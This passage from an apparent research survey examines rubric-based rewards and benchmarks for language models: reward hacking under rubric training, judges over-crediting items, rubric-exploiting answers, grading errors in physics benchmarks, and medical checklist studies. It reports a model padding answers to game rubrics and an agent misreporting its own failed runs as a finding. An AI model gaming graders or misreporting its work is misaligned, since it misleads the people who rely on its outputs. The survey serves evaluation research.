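| ProRubric, which rewrites the items as two to five broad requirements | 36.8 | 35.0 |
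| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |

Grouping the items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone did not explain the loss. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also gives each requirement a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it still scored 17 points below the untrained model.

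It is less clear that the formula is the cause, because the judge's task also changed. In the grouped version, the judge reads several items together and returns one verdict. A cleaner test would keep the separate verdicts and have a program combine them in different ways.

Another of the paper's results suggests that missing items matter about as much. The researchers added one item to the weighted sum, on whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. The paper doesn't count this item as part of its method because it resembles what the physicians' items check. But one would expect that resemblance if the original rubrics had left out something physicians care about. The two explanations are compatible, since the rubrics didn't penalize clutter and the weighted sum rewarded it.

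Another version merged the whole rubric into one broad requirement, making it the closest to the all-or-nothing scoring in *CL-bench*. It reached 36.9 on appropriateness but only 33.5 on coverage. In about two-thirds of cases, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward, so the training program had no better answer to favour. A scoring formula can therefore work well for reporting results but poorly for training.

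The size of the reversal also depends on the subject. On 200 prompts in each of four subjects, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used four general items about relevance, fit, repetition and uncertainty. These are the changes from the untrained model's score:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

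Training on a weighted sum clearly improved the writing, and the paper leaves the reason open.

### Hiding items during training

Another remedy is to keep the model from relying on any single rubric item. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's items from the reward at every step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one item then raises the reward only when that item is kept, while an answer that is better in many respects scores higher whichever items remain.

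The training rubrics give models many opportunities to score points with stock phrases. One rubric, for a question about the usual age for a childhood elbow injury, requires the answer to use each of two names for the same condition at least twice. It also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", although another item requires the answer to be brief and direct.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to other benchmarks: HealthBench-Hard for the medical runs, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for the science runs. *Over-crediting* is the share of items that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

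| Items hidden | HealthBench-Hard, Claude's score | HealthBench-Hard, over-crediting | ResearchQA, Claude's score | ResearchQA, over-crediting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Without hidden items, the ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Stopping training at the peak would have left the model ten points above the best average in the table. Hiding items slowed the decline but hardly raised the best score.

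It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score keeps rising and scoring with Claude costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric, relative to how likely it was with it. In all four of their runs, this relative likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

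The medical gains from hiding items may be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model with half of the medical items hidden. Its first run scored 26.2%, three points above the run with no items hidden (23.2%), but its second scored 23.1%. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is much larger, but that setting also had only one run.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If two items ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar items and hiding each group together, which raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons. The setting with the 2.8-point gain was run twice, and in the earlier pair of runs, hiding items separately scored 1.1 points higher.

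### Rubrics written from several viewpoints

Hiding rubric items does not add missing ones. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, tried to fill such gaps by having a model write items in five roles: a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist. The combined rubric keeps all the items except exact duplicates.

A test for gaps in the rubrics involved no training. For each of 400 prompts, a small model wrote one rubric from a single viewpoint and another from all five. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to satisfy every item but be poor in every respect the rubric didn't cover. GPT-4o then graded the overall quality of these answers from 0 to 10. The grades should be higher when a rubric leaves fewer qualities unchecked.

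Fu and colleagues conclude that poor answers can pass rubrics written from a single viewpoint. In one example, a user asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-viewpoint rubric requires all of them to be covered, while the rubric that combines viewpoints gives credit for saying this is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers in this test, so the test would miss any defect GPT-4o can't recognise. The combined rubrics also tend to have more items, which leaves fewer gaps regardless of viewpoint. However, the variety of roles seems to help beyond the number of items. In a separate test of choosing the best answer, a 3-billion-parameter model was right 51.2% of the time with the five roles and 43.9% of the time with five single-viewpoint rubrics pooled together.

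The researchers then trained a model of that size with each kind of rubric. These are its scores on HealthBench-Hard:

| Quality | Untrained | Single viewpoint | Five viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Awareness of context | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Communication | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| Following instructions | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 |
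| Average | 25.6 | 28.7 | 32.1 |

Nearly all the advantage of using five viewpoints instead of one came from communication and following instructions, while accuracy was slightly lower. The extra viewpoints may have covered more qualities, but they did not improve the medical content.

### When judges disagree about quality

In most of these experiments, "quality" means the verdict of another model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of model can matter. Two judges compared answers from the untrained model and the one trained on a weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, they preferred the untrained model this often:

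| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the training succeeded according to one judge and failed according to the other. The trained model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the judges apparently weighed these qualities differently. Scientists might also disagree with one another, but none evaluated the answers.

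For medicine, the judges at least agree that appropriateness fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain. It was 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8 according to a model related to the training judge. On HealthBench's general items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The gap is wider on items about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), which may matter here because the answers quadrupled in length.

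All of the training experiments used Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none trained a model to follow a long rulebook or manual. Procedural items could be harder to exploit, because an exact command is either in the plan or missing. But they could also be easier to exploit, because many combine an action with a condition or a deadline, and judges most often credited items of that kind by mistake.

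### Benchmarks that nobody trained on

A model that takes *CL-bench* normally sees neither the rubric nor the judge's verdicts, so it can't adapt to them as these models did. The error rates from late in training are therefore not estimates of the benchmark's own error rate.

Training a model on other rubrics can still raise its score on a benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on HealthBench, yet their medical run with the stronger judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31. A leaderboard would have shown an improvement of nearly half, but the panel's overall rating of the HealthBench answers without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7, and the answers became two-thirds longer. Part of the gap between two models' scores may therefore come from how much rubric training each has had, even if neither developer used the benchmark.

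Leaked rubrics are a greater danger to benchmarks than training with a model as the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tests, the untrained model scored 0.25 without the rubric in its prompt and 0.75 with it. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge never raised the score given by the panel above 0.38. If a benchmark publishes its rubrics, a developer could train on them by accident, and an agent with web access might find them during the test.

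A model that can see the rubric may even score higher by giving a wrong answer. Qin and colleagues collected tasks in which the evidence can't support the conclusion the user demands. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contained no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave points for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

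Across 11 rubric-writing models, such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. An attack counted as a success if the answer went beyond the evidence and scored at least as high as the honest answer. These rates depend heavily on the model that checks the answers against the evidence. On 45 of the harder tasks, three versions of the checker gave success rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same answers.

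All-or-nothing scoring offers some protection, since extra material can't make up for a missing airspace request, but it doesn't discourage clutter. Zhong and colleagues classify only about 8% of *CL-bench* items as exclusions or prohibitions, close to the 8.6% of points in the medical rubrics, although the two classifications differ.

Benchmark builders can look for these incentives without training a model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again. Mentioning something from the rubric without explaining it raised the weighted score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Even with ProRubric, deleting the advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points. In science, where many items require a derivation, a bare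 mention left the score unchanged for 195 of 300 answers.

The builders of a procedural benchmark could test its rubric by taking a correct drone plan and either deleting the airspace request or moving it after the launch. Either change should make the plan fail. They could also add pages of general safety advice to a failing plan. If the plan then passes, the rubric rewards padding.

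## Checks of rubric scores against outside evidence

Deleting the airspace request from a drone plan tests whether the score changes when the plan has a fault the builders already know about, but not whether high scores generally indicate good work. To test that, researchers have to compare the scores with evidence from outside the rubric.

### Four kinds of evidence

There are four main comparisons, shown here for the library task from the first section:

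| What should happen if the score is valid | How to test it on the library task | What a good result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Known experts score high | Compare experienced librarians with new staff | The librarians may score high only because they write more |
| Scores match experts' overall judgement | Have librarians rate the answers without the rubric | The rubric and the librarians may both favour long answers |
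| Scores predict success at real work | Check whether high-scoring models handle real disputes about fines well | The score may only reflect general ability, which helps with everything |
| Scores fall without the needed knowledge | Take away the library's rules | The items may ask for unimportant details of the rules |

Each test misses something different, so the case for validity, meaning that a score measures an ability, is stronger when several tests agree. The last test is by far the cheapest because it needs no people.

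### What CL-bench has and lacks

Dou and colleagues ran the last of these tests on *CL-bench*, where GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of the sampled tasks without the source documents. Results for individual rubric items would be more informative. A task counts as solved only if the model meets every item, so GPT-5.1 could have met 20% or 60% of the items without the documents and still solved almost no tasks. The difference matters because an item that a model can meet without the document doesn't test whether it learned anything from the document. Items about a friendly tone are likely examples.

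A finer test would delete one passage at a time. Without the passage on airspace clearance, a model should miss the item on the airspace request but still fill in the drone's number and destination. If it still met that item, the item would not be testing what the model learned from the passage.

Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as an ability that humans naturally have, but they do not report how people score on the benchmark's tasks, so GPT-5.1's solving rate of 23.7% is hard to interpret. If careful people could solve 90% of the tasks, the model was far behind. If they could solve only 30%, the low scores would mostly reflect the difficulty of satisfying 16 or 17 items at once, along with the judge's mistakes.

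Experts in invented rules are hard to find, because only the author has years of experience with a fictional legal code. Researchers could create some by giving one group a day with the rulebook, then compare them with a group given 20 minutes. The first group should score clearly higher. If people solve around half the tasks, 100 tasks would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

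Some *CL-bench* tasks build on the standard solutions to earlier ones, so the experts seem to have written at least some reference answers. It may therefore be possible to run an even easier check by having the judge grade these answers. It should pass nearly all of them, and if it didn't, the rubrics or the judge would probably be at fault.

Dou and colleagues also don't compare the scores with practitioners' overall ratings of the answers, or with how well the models do at real work.

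### Grading the experts' own papers

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did grade experts' work. The benchmark has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent receives a short brief, like one from the head of a research group, and has up to 10 hours to produce numerical results and a paper. Code checks the numbers, then a reviewer agent running GPT-5.6 Sol checks the paper, files and work log against a rubric.

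The scoring combines all-or-nothing rules with partial credit. A run scores zero unless it passes the code checks and meets every essential item, which the paper calls a "blocker". Each of the other items earns a mark s of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight w from 1 to 10:

quality score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (2 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

For 33 tasks, the physicists supplied their own papers or manuscripts on the research. The reviewer agent graded these on the items that concern the manuscript, and the average score was 96.2%.

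The high score makes it less likely that the rubrics required things good physicists don't write, or that the reviewer agent couldn't recognise what they required. But each physicist wrote both the rubric and the paper, so some of the agreement comes from shared authorship. A physicist who prefers a certain method or considers a certain reference essential will probably include it in both. A harder test would use papers on the same problems by physicists who hadn't seen the rubrics. The average also doesn't show how many of the 33 papers met every essential item.

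The physicists reported spending about 270 days on each original project, while the agents had 10 hours, so 96.2% is not a human baseline for the agents to match.

The rubrics make a large difference to the results:

| Model | Runs with correct numbers | Runs that also met every essential item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
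| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 missed an essential item in about 40% of the runs in which its numbers were right. Gemini 4 Argon clearly led Claude Opus 5 on the numbers, but that lead disappeared when the rubrics were applied. The scores of the physicists' own papers suggest that the items about the manuscript were not needlessly strict, since needless strictness should have lowered those scores too. The papers can't provide similar evidence about items that require the reviewer to inspect the log, such as those on invented results.

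The task authors also examined all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort, and a team of physicists rechecked their reports. They concluded that nine of the 143 failed runs should have passed, which raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Those nine runs were 6% of the original failures but more than a quarter of the passes after correction. The corrected rate still counts any runs that passed by mistake.

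Most of the failures seem to have been about substance. The reviewers attributed 48% of them to a lack of rigour, 34% to poor physical intuition, 27% to weak use of the literature and 26% to failure to follow instructions, with some runs assigned more than one cause. One common fault was circular checking, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

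### When experts regrade the failures

You and colleagues liken their nine cases to the findings of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which far more of the failures were wrong. For that study, physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. Each question has one final answer, which a program or a model compares with a reference, so these are not rubric benchmarks.

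The reviewers put each error down to the benchmark (a faulty question or reference answer), the grader or the model:

| Benchmark | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

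The model was responsible for only 19 of the 308 errors, about 6%. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two standard conventions applied, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. One grader error was on PHYBench, where the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the program awarded no credit, although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

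Rule-based programs caused most of the grader errors. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use them, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, which use model judges, only seven of the 120 errors came from the grader. The study is therefore stronger evidence of problems with questions and reference answers than of problems with model judges.

The way the researchers chose questions makes the benchmarks look worse than they are. For the first four benchmarks in the table, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. A strong model fails few fair questions, so this sample has a higher share of unfair ones than the full benchmark. Reviewing only failures also can't uncover wrong answers that were marked correct.

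GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a well-known set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. That is about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so the entire rise comes from dropping 86 questions. The rise is justified if the reviewers were right about those questions, but too large if some of them were just hard.

The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, is more convincing because the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, the score rose from 32.3% on 70 questions to 87.5% on the 54 that the team reviewed and kept. The model scored 82.6% before the reviewers changed the wording of any CritPt question, so most of that gap comes from differences in grading. The team did not have the official answers, so the reviewers worked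 out their own.

Rubrics can have the same faults. An item can contain a wrong number, which is equivalent to a wrong reference answer, or demand something the user never asked for, which is equivalent to an unclear question. But the rate of faults in this study can't be assumed for rubrics. Physicists rejected 94% of the error verdicts in this study and 6% of the failure verdicts in *FrontierPhysics*. Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions, and part may come from the review that each *FrontierPhysics* task went through. The first reviewers in *FrontierPhysics* had also written the tasks, which may have made them slower to find fault.

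A rubric can give a high score to an answer whose final result is wrong. Asked for the sum of three factors, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts but then added their reciprocals. An answer key gives no credit for this. A rubric with one item for each factor and one for the sum would give 75%, although the answer is useless to anyone who needs the sum.

Even a corrected score may predict little about more open-ended work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt questions but passed 7.1% of its *FrontierPhysics* runs. *FrontierPhysics* has a stricter pass mark, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but success on well-posed questions doesn't guarantee success at research.

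### Grading real office work by hand

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Six models each had one attempt per task, with about as much context as a new employee would get and no human help.

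Epoch's measure is also a rubric score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines it as the share of listed requirements for a human employee's work that a model's work meets. But the list reflects what an actual employer will accept, and people do the grading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

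Epoch separately publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table sets it beside the hand-graded scores:

| Round | Model | Index | Items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October, the model with the higher index score did no better at the work. In November, two models with about the same index score were 17 points apart. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the index score for Fable 5.2.

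The index also covers subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, where answers can often be graded with answer keys or code, so this is not evidence against rubric benchmarks in particular. A single score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index's mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. Two models could tie overall and still differ greatly on the kind of work Epoch does.

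With so few tasks, the size of the gap is also uncertain. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be only a few points. The rounds may not be fully comparable either, because Epoch drops tasks that models have learned to do. For example, it removed a basic chart task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

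The October results also help in choosing a scoring formula. Although the best models met 65% of the items, Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could get most of the steps right and still mislead readers with its conclusion.

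Passing every item isn't always enough for real work either. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, runs a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks and a panel of three judges. The firm added a separate check of each document against its sources, and according to its *All evaluations*, work that contains a serious invented claim now gets no credit even if it passes every item.

In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, Epoch AI expects progress on benchmarks with tasks drawn from real jobs to go along with real usefulness. But these tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that a model could take over a whole job.

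### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools were choosing between checklists and overall judgement long before language models existed. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), a candidate carries out a task at each of a series of short stations, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner can score the candidate with a checklist of actions, such as asking about sleep, or with a global rating scale, which covers broad qualities such as how well the candidate organises the interview.

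In 1998, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings on an examination of surgical trainees, in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales for Assessing Performance on an OSCE-format Examination*. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores, distinguished better between levels of training, and agreed better with other measures of ability. Having the examiners also fill in a checklist did not improve their global ratings.

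A year later, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested directly whether checklist scores rise with expertise, in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*. They recruited 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each person interviewed two actors for 15 minutes apiece, and an examiner completed a yes/no checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors had the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores, and both differences were statistically significant.

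The usual explanation is that experienced doctors form a likely diagnosis early and ask only the questions that would confirm it or rule it out. A student who works through every standard question collects more ticks. The study fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the examiners may have been rewarding a confident manner. The study is also small, with 42 people and two interviews each.

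Later evidence is kinder to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that had used both methods on the same simulated tasks, in *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-based Assessment*, published in 2015. About half the studies concerned surgery, and others covered endoscopy, resuscitation and anaesthesia. These are the average reliabilities, where 1 would be perfect:

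| Type of consistency | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Examiners agreed with each other at least as much when using checklists as when using global ratings, and the evidence that scores distinguished trainees of different levels was usually similar for both methods. Scores from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.76, so they mostly ranked candidates alike.

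Global ratings were more consistent between stations than checklist scores were. If the exams in the two averages were about equally long, an exam scored by checklist would need about 80% more stations to be as reliable as one scored by global ratings. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because an examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks for every quality.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast with Hodges and colleagues' findings. A resuscitation or an endoscopy has steps that every competent person should carry out, so a list of steps describes good performance fairly well. A diagnostic interview can be done well in many ways, and an expert may do it in fewer steps.

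### How far the medical results apply to models

By that reasoning, checklists should work better for tasks like the drone delivery, where the documentation fixes the steps, than for open requests for advice. More than half the items in *CL-bench* test local rules, and many of these are closer to steps in a procedure than to questions in an interview. The medical evidence therefore raises the most concern about items that require visible working or extra coverage, such as the two intermediate speeds in the electron task, but doesn't justify rejecting the benchmark's rubrics as a whole. A model that found the angle by a shorter route would lose those items, much as the family doctors lost ticks on their checklists.

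But the candidates in the Hodges study had 15 minutes, so each standard question took time away from something else. A model can easily add another paragraph, so it can be thorough without being less expert. A strong model may therefore do well on a checklist where a strong doctor does badly. This is worse for the reader, who has to find the important advice in a longer text. It happened in the medical training experiments in the previous section, where the answers met more items but were much longer.

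Regehr and colleagues recommended global ratings by experts who had watched the candidate work. A benchmark that replaced its rubric with an overall grade from a model would have no such expert. Ratings by human experts have a weakness too, since the length of the answers may account for much of the lawyers' success in ranking them in *JudgmentBench*. Overall ratings of written answers need some control for length before they can serve as the standard.

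A version of the Hodges experiment for models would be fairly simple. Practitioners would write short expert answers to a sample of *CL-bench* tasks, and a model would write answers that cover everything in the document but get the main decision wrong. The benchmark's judge would score both sets with the rubrics, and other practitioners would rate them without the rubrics. If the model's answers scored higher on the rubrics but lower in the practitioners' ratings, the rubric items would be rewarding coverage over competence. The all-or-nothing rule might hide this by failing both sets, so the researchers should also report the share of items met.

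### How often benchmarks are checked

Few benchmarks have a full set of such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review concerns *construct validity*, which is validity for an abstract quality, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Its main counts include:

- about 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
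- about 27% chose at least some of their tasks because they were convenient to collect;
- about 53% offered evidence of construct validity;
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

Most of these benchmarks use answer keys rather than rubrics, so the counts describe common practice in the field, not the quality of rubrics. They also can't distinguish strong evidence from weak. *CL-bench* would do well on such a count because it defines the ability it targets, reports the variation over three runs and includes the no-document test, even though it scored no human answers.
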